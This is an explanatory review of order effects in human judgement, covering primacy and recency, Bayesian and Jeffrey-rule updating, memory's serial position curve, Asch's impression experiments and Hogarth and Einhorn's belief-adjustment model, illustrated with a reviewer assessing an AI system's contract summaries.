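# Order effects in human judgement: primacy, recency and belief revision

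## What an order effect is, and when it is a mistake

People who get the same information in a different order often remember, believe or choose different things. Psychologists call this an order effect when only the order causes the difference. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an AI system summarises contracts well enough for her firm to use. She reads ten summaries, seven good and three with serious errors. If the three bad ones come first, she distrusts the system from then on and rejects it. If they come last, she has already decided that the system is sound, so she attributes the errors to bad luck and approves it. The summaries are the same in both cases, so at most one of her verdicts can be right.

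Her reaction is a primacy effect, an order effect in which earlier items count for more than later ones. In a recency effect, later items count for more. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes a recency effect among 315 physicians who estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. Their average estimate was 0.67 when they knew only her complaint. Among physicians who next read her history and physical examination, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they read the laboratory results. Among those who read the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after they read the history and examination. Both groups had read the same information by the end, but the group that read the laboratory results last finished eight percentage points lower.

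An experiment needs at least two orders to detect an order effect, but comparing only two can miss one. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a long review of the field, defines both primacy and recency relative to the middle of the sequence. Primacy means that early items outweigh middle ones, and recency means that late items do. One person can therefore show both. Someone who gives double weight to the first and last of ten items would give the same answer if the list were reversed, so an experimenter who compared the two orders would find no order effect. Benjamin points out that the usual design shows only which of the two effects dominates, and he knew of no experiment designed to identify both.

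### The Bayesian benchmark

Whether the reviewer has made a mistake depends on how she should have used her ten summaries. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when beliefs are expressed as odds, where 4 to 1 that a system is reliable means a probability of 0.8. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that item if the system is reliable divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unreliable. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

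posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2

Suppose the reviewer starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1. A good summary of a very hard contract has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a small error elsewhere has a ratio of 1/2. If she reads the good summary first, her odds rise to 4 and then fall to 2. If she reads the error first, they fall to 1/2 and then rise to 2. Either way she ends at 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Halfway through, her probability is 0.8 in one order and 0.33 in the other, so a difference at that point doesn't indicate a mistake. Benjamin shows that grouping makes no difference either, so she could treat the two summaries as a single item with a ratio of 2 and get the same result.

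This follows from simple arithmetic, since a product is the same in any order. So is a sum, and some Bayesian methods store their evidence as sums. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) presents a record that an AI agent keeps of how reliable its sources have been. Each checked observation only adds a term to two running totals, so it takes only a few lines to prove that the record does not depend on the order of a fixed set of these observations.

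Because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", Bayes' rule has to give the hypothesis the same probability in both orders, as *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* sets out. This holds even when the items of evidence are not independent, though dependence changes how far each item moves the odds. Suppose reliable systems pass test A 50% of the time, test B 80% of the time and both tests 40% of the time, while for unreliable systems the figures are 25%, 20% and 10%. The tests are dependent among unreliable systems, since independent tests would give 5% for both. If a reviewer starts at even odds and learns first of a pass on A, her odds double to 2 to 1, and a pass on B then doubles them to 4 to 1. If she learns of the pass on B first, her odds go straight to 4 to 1, and the pass on A leaves them unchanged.

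If we treat the physicians' average estimates as one person's beliefs, the laboratory results multiplied the odds of infection by about 0.29 when they came last and by about 0.39 when they came first. That difference alone would not be an error, since a laboratory result can mean more or less once the history is known. The error is that the final estimates differed between the two orders when they should have been equal.

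The argument does assume that a person starts from one definite set of probabilities. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) analyses someone who is unsure which starting probabilities to use, so she holds several sets and, after each piece of news, keeps only those that fit it well enough. Discarded sets do not come back, so her first inference affects later ones and she shows a primacy effect, even though each calculation follows Bayes' rule. To avoid this, she has to keep all the sets and update each one. The reviewer who meets three errors at the start and stops considering that they might be bad luck is doing something similar.

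### When order carries information

The order of a fixed list of facts should not affect the conclusion. Sometimes, though, an item's position is itself one of the facts, so moving the item changes the evidence. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) rules this out by requiring the data to be exchangeable, meaning that any reordering is exactly as probable as the original. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, uses a somewhat stricter condition, under which every signal comes from the same source with the same error rate and, once the truth is given, doesn't help predict the next signal.

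A source that changes over time breaks both conditions. Suppose the developer updates the AI system between the reviewer's first and second batches of summaries, and she has to judge the version now in use. As before, one batch has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the system's favour and the other a ratio of 1/2. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the update left reliability unchanged, and that otherwise the new version has a 50% chance of being reliable. If the favourable batch comes first, she gives the old version a 0.8 probability of being reliable. Averaging this with 0.5 gives a starting probability of 0.65 for the new version, which the unfavourable batch lowers to 0.48. If the unfavourable batch comes first, the probability is 0.33 for the old version and starts at 0.42 for the new one, and the favourable batch raises it to 0.74. Her judgements show a recency effect of 26 points even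 though she followed Bayes' rule throughout, and it would have been a mistake to give both batches equal weight.

In the other common case, the speaker chose the order. If a vendor arranges the demonstration, and vendors usually show their best work first, then a mediocre first output is a worse sign than the same output shown seventh. Sarnoff mentions that lawyers and news outlets could sway an audience by rearranging what they present. A juror who knows that the lawyer arranged the witnesses has more to reason from than one who believes the order was random. In such settings, people can err by reading meaning into an accidental order or by failing to notice that someone chose it.

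### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

So far the evidence has been something the reviewer could write down as a fact, such as an error in a summary. Often there is no such fact. Someone who glances at a tablecloth in a dim room may come away thinking that it is probably blue, and be unable to say what exactly she saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases like this. The experience directly sets a new probability for the proposition it bears on, here "the cloth is blue", and other beliefs move along with it, provided that the experience has not disturbed what she would believe given that the cloth is blue, or given that it is not:

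new P(A) = new P(blue) × P(A, if blue) + new P(not blue) × P(A, if not blue)

Let A be "this is the guest-room cloth", with a probability of 0.9 if the cloth is blue and 0.1 if it is not. If a first glance sets the probability of blue at 0.8, the probability of A becomes 0.74. If a second glance sets blue at 0.4, A falls to 0.42. If the 0.4 glance comes first instead, the person ends at 0.8 for blue and 0.74 for A. Only the last setting affects the final probabilities, which looks like the most extreme form of recency, built into a rule for rational belief.

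One response is that Jeffrey's rule suits a particular job. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests using it to correct a belief, and using a rule due to Judea Pearl to improve one. Pearl's rule treats the same numbers as the strength of the evidence and multiplies them in, so 0.8 becomes a likelihood ratio of 4 and 0.4 a ratio of 2/3. From even odds, both orders then lead to odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73. The paper adds that sensitivity to order may even be welcome in a model of human thinking, since human thinking has it too. That concerns how people do think, and leaves open whether a reasonable person should let the last glance determine the belief.

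The philosopher Hartry Field and, after him, the mathematician Carl Wagner answered more directly that the reversal compares the wrong things. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the idea to letters that Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The 0.4 after the second glance rests on everything the person knew by then, including what she learned from the first. The Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, isolates what the person learned from a single glance. The first glance raised the odds of blue from even to 4 to 1, a factor of 4. The second lowered them to 2 to 3, a factor of 1/6. If these factors are swapped, the odds go from 1 to 1/6 and then to 2/3, which is again a probability of 0.4. A person who moves first to 0.4 and then to 0.8 has gone through factors of 2/3 and 6. She has learned different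 things, so nobody should expect her to end in the same place. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, concludes that the worry about order was unjustified, because identical learning means identical Bayes factors, and revisions with identical factors give the same result in either order.

The mathematics is sound, but there is a dispute over whether a Bayes factor captures what an experience contributes. Field tied his version of the factor to the sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the stimulus would then drive belief towards certainty. With a factor of 4 per glance, three identical glances at the cloth would take someone from 0.5 to above 0.98, although she has seen nothing new. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops the link to the stimulus. He requires the learning to match instead, so a repeated glance that teaches nothing has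 a factor of 1.

Schwarz's *Bayes factors* uses the same tablecloth to show a drawback of this rescue. A first look may raise someone's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, which is a factor of 6 (the post's figure of 8 is a slip). The factor is about 1 for someone on a fifth look, or someone who has already seen the cloth in daylight, and around 0.44 for someone who suspects that the lamp makes green things look blue. So the factor depends on what the person already believed, including what they learned from earlier evidence. Once the factors are fixed, the order doesn't matter, but the factor for a given look may change with its place in the sequence.

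Marc Lange also defended Jeffrey's rule, arguing that reversing the two probabilities does not reverse the two experiences behind them, so the rule can fail to commute for probabilities without failing to commute for experiences. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this only moves the problem. If the rule's inputs are probabilities, it fails to commute them, and if it commutes something else, that is the wrong kind of thing to commute. Jonathan Weisberg raised a related problem about learning only later that the lamp was tinted. He argued that once the glance has raised the probability of blue, neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule allows this information to reverse the increase. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, answers that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of alternatives, one that fails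 the rule's precondition. Gallow accepts the problem and proposes a different updating rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory.

On the narrow question of order, Field and Wagner seem to be right that the reversal of 0.8 and 0.4 does not by itself show that anyone is irrational. But their answer makes an order effect harder to prove in ordinary life, because an observer who hears the reviewer say "0.4" after her last summary cannot tell whether she forgot the earlier summaries or took them into account.

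### How an experiment isolates an order effect

Experimenters get round this by supplying evidence whose likelihood ratio everyone can work out, from a source that cannot change. In Sarnoff's design there are two decks of ten cards, one mostly blue and one mostly orange, and participants judge which deck their cards come from. Each card goes back after the draw, so the chances stay the same throughout. In one version 60% of the cards in each deck have the majority colour, and a blue card has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Two blue cards and one orange card should therefore leave an undecided person at 0.6 for the blue deck wherever the orange card falls. The same participant meets it in first, second and third place in different rounds. Since the totals are equal, any consistent gap between the three answers belongs to the order. (Later sections take up what such experiments found, and the belief-adjustment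 model of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, which explains when to expect primacy and when recency.)

Outside card games no one knows the right answer, so researchers have to rely more on the design of the experiment. They keep the items the same and assign the order at random, so that differences between people or cases can't explain a difference in judgement. They also counterbalance, showing each order equally often. In the mock-jury experiments that *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* summarises, participants read the prosecution first in a random half of the cases and the defence first in the rest. The difference between the halves measures the order effect, and their average gives an estimate of guilt that favours neither side because of its place in the order.

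Ten summaries can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, far too many to show. A common shortcut is to use ten orders that follow the same sequence, each starting one summary later and wrapping around at the end, so that every summary appears once in every position. This balances position but not which summary follows which.

Counterbalancing is easy enough that studies use it as a check even when order is not their subject. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the judgements of people and language models that received information about gender in different orders. The order made no detectable difference to people's judgements, with effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.07 out of a maximum of 1. It had a small but statistically significant effect on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.28. Order effects are common, but researchers should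 not assume that a new task will show one.

### Evidence, options and cases

The reviewer's ten summaries were all evidence for one belief about one system, so the Bayesian argument applies directly. The same ten texts could instead come from ten rival systems, from which she must choose one, or be ten separate pieces of work that she must each pass or fail.

When the items are options in a single choice, there is no posterior probability to get right, so the test is whether a reviewer picks the same system wherever it appears in the list. Preferring an option because of its place, regardless of its content, is called position bias. A single reviewer who finds two systems equally good loses nothing by taking the first. But if a hundred such reviewers see the same list and all take the first, the vote is unanimous, and anyone who reads it as a measure of quality will wrongly conclude that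 the first system is much better.

Each case in a queue should get the verdict it would get alone, unless earlier cases help in judging it. The first few exam papers, for example, can rightly matter a little because they show the marker how hard the questions were. In a well-known American poll, the order of the questions changed the answers. Pollsters asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, half of them about Clinton first. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira and de Barros, 2021) reproduces the results. Clinton got 53% when he came first and 59% after Gore, while Gore got 75% when he came first and 65% after Clinton. The gap between the two men was 22 points among first answers and 6 points among second answers.

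Moreira and de Barros doubt that such a pattern breaks the laws of probability. To answer a question one has to reflect, and they treat the reflection as a small experiment that changes the beliefs with which the person meets the next question. If *a* is the chance of a yes to the first question, *b* the chance of a yes to the second question when it is asked alone, and *c* the chance of a yes to both, their formula implies that the second answer shifts by

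(2*a* − 1)(*c* − *ab*) / (2*a*² − 2*a* + 1)

The shift is zero if the two answers are unrelated or if *a* is one half. With the poll's averages, the formula can produce Clinton's 6-point rise after Gore. It cannot produce Gore's 10-point fall, because *a* is then 0.53, and a value that close to one half limits the shift to less than two points in either direction. The model establishes that a Bayesian can show an order effect between questions, but Gore's fall needs another explanation.

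The poll also shows that counterbalancing spreads the influence of one question on the other across the results but does not remove it. Averaged over the two orders, Clinton stands at 56% and Gore at 70%, a 14-point gap that appeared in neither group of respondents. Only the answers each group gave to its first question, before the other name had come up, are free of that influence.

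## How position in a list affects what people remember

Memory is one possible cause of order effects. If the reviewer can recall only the first and last few of her ten summaries when she decides, the middle ones can hardly affect her verdict. Psychologists know a good deal about how an item's position affects recall, but this explains less about judgements than one might expect, because people often form an opinion as they read and keep it after they have forgotten what they read.

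### The serial position curve

In the standard task, free recall, people see or hear a list of words one at a time and then name as many as they can in any order. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* describes a 1962 experiment in which Bennet Murdock gave 103 psychology students lists of 10 to 40 words, with one word every second or every two seconds. He plotted the chance of recalling a word against its place in the list, which gives a serial position curve. Recall was good for the first three or four words, stayed lower and flat through the middle, and rose again over the last eight. The rise at the end appeared even with 40 words, though the shorter lists had less of a flat middle.

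In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined*, Tarnow calculated from Murdock's results that people recalled 6.4 words from a list of 10 but only 8.1 from a list of 40. He also calculated that the first word was 1.5 times as likely to be recalled as the worst-remembered middle word in lists of 10 words presented at two seconds each, and 3.5 times as likely in lists of 40 words at one second each. Speed affected this ratio even when the list length stayed the same. With 20 words, it was 2.4 at two seconds each and 3.3 at one second each.

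### Why people remember the beginning

The usual explanation for the primacy effect in recall is that people practise the early words more. Rundus (1970), in *An Analysis of Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, tested this by showing 25 students lists of 20 nouns, with each noun shown for five seconds, and asking them to spend the time repeating aloud any words they liked from the list. At the start, the first word was the only one they could repeat. On average they repeated it during 7.5 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 2.3 for a word in the middle and 1.0 for the last word. When Rundus compared words that people had repeated equally often, the first four were recalled no better than those in positions 5 to 16.

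That comparison leaves open whether people simply repeat the words they already find memorable. Rundus therefore cites an earlier experiment in which he and two colleagues told people to repeat only the word on display. The primacy effect shrank sharply, but the recency effect stayed the same. In *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*, Glenberg and colleagues got a similar result with word pairs when they discouraged rehearsal by making the task between pairs harder or by not asking people to memorise the pairs. The first item often keeps a small advantage even when rehearsal is limited in these ways. Lohnas (2022), in *Free recall and memory search*, mentions extra attention to the start of a list as one possible reason.

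### Two memory stores, and the evidence against them

The end of the list seemed to need a different explanation. Rundus's students recalled 96% of the words they were still repeating when the list ended, wherever those words had appeared in it. He interpreted this using Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's theory that memory has two stores. The short-term store holds a few items that are easy to retrieve, but new items soon replace them. Rehearsing an item keeps it there longer, so more information about it can pass into the long-term store. On this theory, recency comes from the short-term store and primacy from the long-term one.

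Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had already found support for this in 1966. They showed soldiers lists of 15 words and asked them to recall each list either at once or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. According to Simply Psychology, 30 seconds of counting removed the recency effect completely but made little difference to recall of the beginning and middle of the list. In a companion experiment, showing the words more slowly improved recall of the beginning and middle but did little for the last few words. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* describes two later experiments in which delay again affected recall only at the end of the list.

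An experiment designed to produce no recency cast doubt on the theory. Bjork (2001), in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory*, recounts how he and William Whitten gave people word pairs to learn, with arithmetic before and after each pair and more arithmetic before the test. The final stretch of arithmetic was long enough to empty the short-term store, yet people still recalled the last pairs best. Baddeley and Hitch (1993), in *The recency effect*, point to the same pattern over weeks in rugby players' memory of their matches and drivers' memory of where they had parked.

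Baddeley and Hitch raise two other objections to explaining recency by a short-term store. In one study, people worked through 45 items of three very different kinds, such as riddles, sounds and objects, in rotation. When asked to recall one kind at a time, they showed a recency effect for each, which would require three short-term stores. In another study, people had to hold a string of digits in mind while they studied words. The digits should have filled the short-term store and eliminated recency, but they only made people worse at recalling the earlier words.

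Bjork and Whitten proposed that recency depends on the ratio of the time between items to the time from the items to the test. The psychologist Robert Crowder compared this to looking back from a moving train at telephone poles, which seem to merge as they get farther away. If items come 12 seconds apart, the ratio is 1 after a 12-second wait but only 1/6 after 72 seconds, so recency should weaken. If items come a week apart and the test is two weeks later, the ratio is 1/2, so recency should be stronger than in the 72-second case, even though the wait is thousands of times longer. According to Bjork, Glenberg's group found that this ratio predicted the size of the effect well for gaps of 4 seconds to 7 days and waits of up to 14 days.

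The rule also implies that every recency effect eventually disappears. When Bjork and Whitten tested people on four lists at the end of a session, people no longer remembered the last pairs within each list best, but they did remember the most recent lists best. By the next day, that advantage had disappeared too.

### How a drifting context produces recency

The ratio rule predicts when recency will occur but does not give a mechanism. Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, proposed one based on mental context, which roughly means whatever else is in a person's mind when she meets a word, such as her surroundings and passing thoughts. Context changes a little at each step, while keeping part of what was there before:

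new context = *ρ* × old context + new input

Here *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that context changes more slowly. The person's memory links each word to the context in which she met it. When she tries to recall the list, her current context serves as the cue. The more closely a word's context resembles this cue, relative to the other words' contexts, the more likely she is to recall that word. In the simplest version, where the new input is random, the similarity between two contexts *n* steps apart is *ρ* to the power *n*.

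If *ρ* is 0.9 and the person recalls the list straight away, the last word has a similarity of 1 and the one before it 0.9, a lead of 0.10. If the person first does arithmetic that takes up 15 steps, the similarities fall to 0.21 and 0.19, and the lead of 0.02 is too small to matter much. This is Glanzer and Cunitz's result. In Bjork and Whitten's design, arithmetic follows every word. If it takes up 15 steps each time, the last word is 15 steps back and the previous one 30, with similarities of 0.21 and 0.04. The lead is then 0.16, so recency returns. This accounts for both results with only one store.

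After recalling one word, people tend to recall one of its neighbours in the list next, more often the word after it than the word before. Drift alone would not explain this. Howard and Kahana propose that recalling a word brings back some of its old context, which then acts as a cue for the words around it. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) explains that such models do not need direct links between words, because the context they share is enough to cue recall.

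Baddeley and Hitch had dismissed an earlier context theory as little more than a new name for time. They noted that people who had parked once at their research unit could mark the right space on a plan a month later, even when asked by post in completely different surroundings. They instead compared recent memories to light bulbs that are still warm and so glow first when the current returns, though they admitted that this was only a verbal sketch. Howard and Kahana's theory partly meets their objection because it specifies how context changes and makes separate predictions about the order of recall. *Predictive representations* (2024) also cites some physical evidence, from a study in which brain activity that lingered from recent items predicted whether people would later recall old and new items together.

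Lohnas notes that people who do a distracting task after every word usually still begin their recall with a recent word, as one-store theories predict and most two-store theories do not. Baddeley and Hitch object to keeping the short-term store and adding a separate mechanism for long-term recency, because the same formula fits both kinds of recency. *A context-based theory of recency and contiguity in free recall* (Sederberg, Howard and Kahana, 2008) uses a single drift process to produce recency over both short and long periods. The one-store explanation therefore looks better for recency, though rehearsal remains the best explanation for most of primacy.

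Newer computer models are consistent with this but add little independent evidence. In *GENESIS* (2025), each stored item carries a marker of when it was experienced. The model reproduces recency and its decline with delay, and without the time markers it no longer tends to recall items in their original order. Since its designers knew these patterns in advance, the match shows only that such markers can produce them. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) models an experiment in which each list was presented five times. In free recall, the curve flattened with each repetition as overall recall improved, so reviewing the same material may be a simple way to remember more of the middle items.

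### Does memory explain judgement?

If people based their opinions on what they could recall, the items they remembered best should also influence their opinions most. In 1963 Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert compared people's opinions with their recall. People heard a series of adjectives describing someone and then said how much they liked that person, a task that goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. The early adjectives had more influence on the impression, but people recalled the late ones better. *Affect and Memory* notes that several studies have found this combination.

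Anderson and Hubert proposed that people remember an impression separately from the words that formed it. Each adjective changes the impression when the listener hears it, and forgetting the adjective later does not undo the change. Dreben, Fiske and Hastie also treated the overall evaluation as independent of the individual items in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, a follow-up study in which 80 students read four items about each person described.

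Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished in 1986 between on-line and memory-based judgements. People form an on-line judgement while the information is arriving, even if they state it only at the end, and construct a memory-based one afterwards from whatever they can recall. Hastie and Park found that memory and judgement were correlated when people had to judge from memory, but usually not when they judged on-line. The reviewer knows from the start that she must approve or reject the system, so her judgement is probably on-line. A colleague who read the same summaries only to learn about the contracts, and then gets an unexpected question about the system's quality, has to rely on memory. If the question comes at once, the last summaries will probably come to mind first. Lohnas reports that after a delay people tend to start their recall nearer the beginning of a list, so the early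 summaries then have a better chance of coming to mind first.

The lack of a correlation may be partly due to how researchers measured memory. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, notes that most of the evidence comes from asking people to recall the original information. In his experiments, a measure based on what people generated themselves correlated with judgement, and a standard recall test did not. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also finds that fuller measures are needed to detect the link. This weakens Anderson and Hubert's argument too. Their result rules out the simple idea that people count up the words they can recall, but people may still rely on memories of their own reactions. Someone may forget the word "stubborn" and still remember thinking that the person would be hard to work with.

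### Two opposing messages, a week apart

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell asked whether forgetting could explain who wins a debate. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a trial over a defective vaporizer so that each side's case formed a single message. Participants read the two messages either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either right after the second message or a week later.

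People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a message keeps half its strength after one week and 40% after two. The third column of the table shows how strong each message would then be at the time of the test, and the last column shows what Miller and Campbell found.

| Time between messages | Time before the test | Strength of first and second message | Order effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
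| None | None | 100% and 100% | None |
| None | One week | 50% and 50% | Primacy |
| One week | None | 50% and 100% | Recency |
| One week | One week | 40% and 50% | None |

Forgetting alone would produce a large recency effect only in the third row, where one message is a week old and the other is fresh. By the time of the test in the fourth row, both messages have been through the period when forgetting is fastest, so the second has a much smaller advantage. When the messages come back to back, both fade together, so forgetting favours neither and cannot explain the primacy effect in the second row. To explain it, Miller and Campbell had to assume that the first message also has a small lasting advantage, which appears once the second is no longer fresh.

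The primacy result has proved harder to reproduce than the recency result, and earlier evidence for it was mixed. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, studies of persuasion in the 1950s had variously found primacy, recency or neither. Miller and Campbell also tested how much their participants remembered of the two cases, but differences in memory did not explain the differences in opinion. The opinion itself may fade over the week, whether or not people still remember the arguments behind it.

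## How each new item moves a belief

People often keep an opinion after forgetting the facts behind it, so some of the effect of order must occur while they are taking in the facts. Several theories describe how far each new item moves the opinion. They explain differently why an item's position affects its influence, so they predict primacy and recency under different conditions.

### Asch's list of traits

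In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) tested how changing only the order of a list of words affects a first impression. One group of 34 people heard that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Everyone then wrote a short description of the person and chose fitting traits from a checklist. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described someone whose problems hindered their abilities.

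Asch then read both orders to 24 new people, starting with the unfavourable one. Fourteen said their impression changed when they heard the second order. The other ten said it did not, and some of them explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

Asch explained that the first words set a direction and people fit the later words to it. "Impulsive" sounds like energy in someone intelligent and industrious, but like poor self-control in someone envious and stubborn. In another experiment, he asked people for synonyms of "strong". Those who had first heard "kind, wise, honest" offered words such as "fearless" and "helpful", while those who had heard "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous" offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". This shows that neighbouring words can change a word's meaning, though Asch did not vary the order of the words in that experiment.

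In a third experiment, Asch told 52 people that the first three traits described one person and the last three another, and only afterwards that all six described the same person. Thirty-two of them had trouble combining the traits, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Among 24 people who heard all six traits as one description from the start, only 9 had trouble, and just two of them mentioned a contradiction. This difference is consistent with the idea that people normally adjust later words to fit earlier ones as they listen.

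Asch's groups were small and he ran no statistical tests. When he put a single dubious word, "evasive", at the end of a favourable list, some people ignored it and others said that it overturned their whole impression. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, repeated the basic comparison in five experiments with 2,882 people and found a small primacy effect. Sullivan also tested whether the effect might be reasonable, because listeners may assume that a speaker mentions the most important trait first. Sullivan told some participants that a person had written the list and others that a computer had put it in random order, and found no evidence that this assumption caused the effect.

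(The replication record in FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* also includes a 2014 failure to find a "primacy-of-warmth effect". That phrase refers to Asch's separate idea that warmth matters more than other traits, and has nothing to do with order.)

Studies that use lists of adjectives may also overstate primacy in real encounters. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) analysed judgements of how people behaved in a series of situations and found no primacy. Judgements of the later situations matched the overall impressions more closely. This differs from recency in a fixed list of words, because a judge who has watched someone several times knows more by the end.

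### Do later words change their meaning or get less attention?

Norman Anderson thought that the later words kept their meaning and simply counted for less. In his averaging model, an impression is a weighted average:

impression = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Each *s* is an item's scale value, or how favourable it is, and each *w* is its weight. The terms with a zero stand for the impression a person has before hearing anything (Birnbaum, 1972). Suppose a listener starts with a neutral impression of 5 out of 10 and hears three words worth 8, 5 and 2. If all the weights are equal, the impression stays at 5 in this order or the reverse. If the initial impression has a weight of 1 and the three words have weights of 3, 2 and 1, it ends at 5.9 when the best word comes first and 4.1 when the worst comes first. In a 1965 experiment, Anderson found that an adjective's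 influence did fall in roughly a straight line with its position.

Ratings alone cannot settle the dispute with Asch, because a later word can produce the same impression whether its meaning has changed (a different *s*) or people have half ignored it (a smaller *w*). Researchers therefore had to change how much attention people paid. In their 1963 study, Anderson and Hubert warned some participants that they would have to recall the adjectives, and the primacy effect disappeared or turned into recency. In 1965, Stewart asked people to rate the person after every adjective, which also makes it hard to ignore the later ones. Stewart found recency, whereas a single rating at the end had given primacy.

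Differences between people support the same conclusion. Ahlering and Parker (1989) used lists of eight favourable and eight unfavourable traits, and found primacy among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard but not among those who do. Primacy also occurs outside judgements of personality. *Number averaging behavior* reports it when people average numbers, and mentions that Anderson and Norman had found it with lists of food in 1964. Earlier numbers seem unlikely to change the meaning of 7 in the way that a person's other traits may make "stubborn" sound better or worse.

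Attention therefore looks like the better explanation of most of the primacy in these tasks. It does not rule out Asch's explanation, since people can both reinterpret a word and pay less attention to it. In 1965, Anderson and Jacobson suggested a third explanation, that people discount later words because they conflict with earlier ones. Later words would then count for less only when they disagreed with the first ones, whereas tiredness should reduce the weight of every late word.

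The simplest version of the model also assumes that a word's weight does not depend on how favourable it is or on the words around it. If so, replacing one good trait with a bad one should lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other traits are. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss results that break this rule, and one popular explanation is that people give unfavourable traits more weight. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) raise a more basic objection in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*. They point out that the theory does not specify what makes attention fall, so it can describe primacy or recency once an experiment has found it but cannot predict which will occur.

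### The belief-adjustment model

Such a prediction was badly needed. When Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed 76 experiments on order in 1992, they counted 36 that found primacy, 35 that found recency and 5 that found neither. Their belief-adjustment model tries to explain the difference. In its basic form, a person starts from her current belief, called the anchor, and moves it a little with every item:

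new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

Beliefs run from 0 to 1. An item's value and reference point depend on which of two ways the person encodes it. One is evaluation, in which she treats the item as evidence for or against a claim, such as "this system is reliable". The value then runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is always 0, so a serious error counts against the system whatever she believed before.

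In estimation, she treats the item as suggesting a position on her belief scale. If she is estimating the share of summaries that are accurate, a batch in which 70% are accurate has a value of 0.7. The reference point is her current belief, so that batch raises an estimate of 0.6 but lowers an estimate of 0.8.

The weight also depends on what she already believes:

- for an item below the reference point, weight = *α* × old belief
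- for an item above it, weight = *β* × (1 − old belief)

Here *α* is her sensitivity to negative evidence and *β* her sensitivity to positive evidence, both between 0 and 1. Someone with a high *α* and a low *β* reacts strongly to errors and hardly at all to successes.

These weights create what Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more bad news lowers her belief and the less good news raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*). To see how this makes order matter, suppose both sensitivities are 1 and the reviewer starts at 0.5, then evaluates one item worth +0.6 and one worth −0.6.

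| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Negative first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the positive item adds 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, which raises the belief to 0.8. The negative item then removes 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. In the second row, the positive item comes last, so the larger adjustment is upward. The last item has the larger effect in both cases because the first item moves the belief to a level where opposing evidence has more effect.

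Under Bayes' rule, a negative item that lowers a person's belief from 0.5 to 0.2 would also lower it from 0.8 to 0.5, so the drop is 0.30 in either position.

The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Let *b* be the starting belief, *p* the strength of the positive item and *n* the strength of the negative one, without its minus sign. With sensitivities of 1, the final beliefs are:

negative first: *p* + *b*(1 − *n*)(1 − *p*)

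positive first: *p* + *b*(1 − *n*)(1 − *p*) − *np*

The two expressions differ only by *np*, the product of the two strengths. In the example the difference is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and it would be the same for a reviewer who started at 0.1 or 0.9. With other sensitivities the difference is *αβnp*, so halving both *α* and *β* cuts it to a quarter. The formula also implies that stronger opposing items produce more recency, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found larger effects when the two items were farther apart in value.

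Two positive items produce the same final belief in either order. Each one closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between the belief and 1, and the fractions left over multiply to the same product. After items worth +0.6 and +0.3, the distance has shrunk to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of what it was, and a belief of 0.5 has risen to 0.86. Two negative items shrink the belief itself in the same way. The model therefore predicts that order should not matter when all the evidence is positive or all of it is negative. This prediction could easily have been false, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets it out for auditors.

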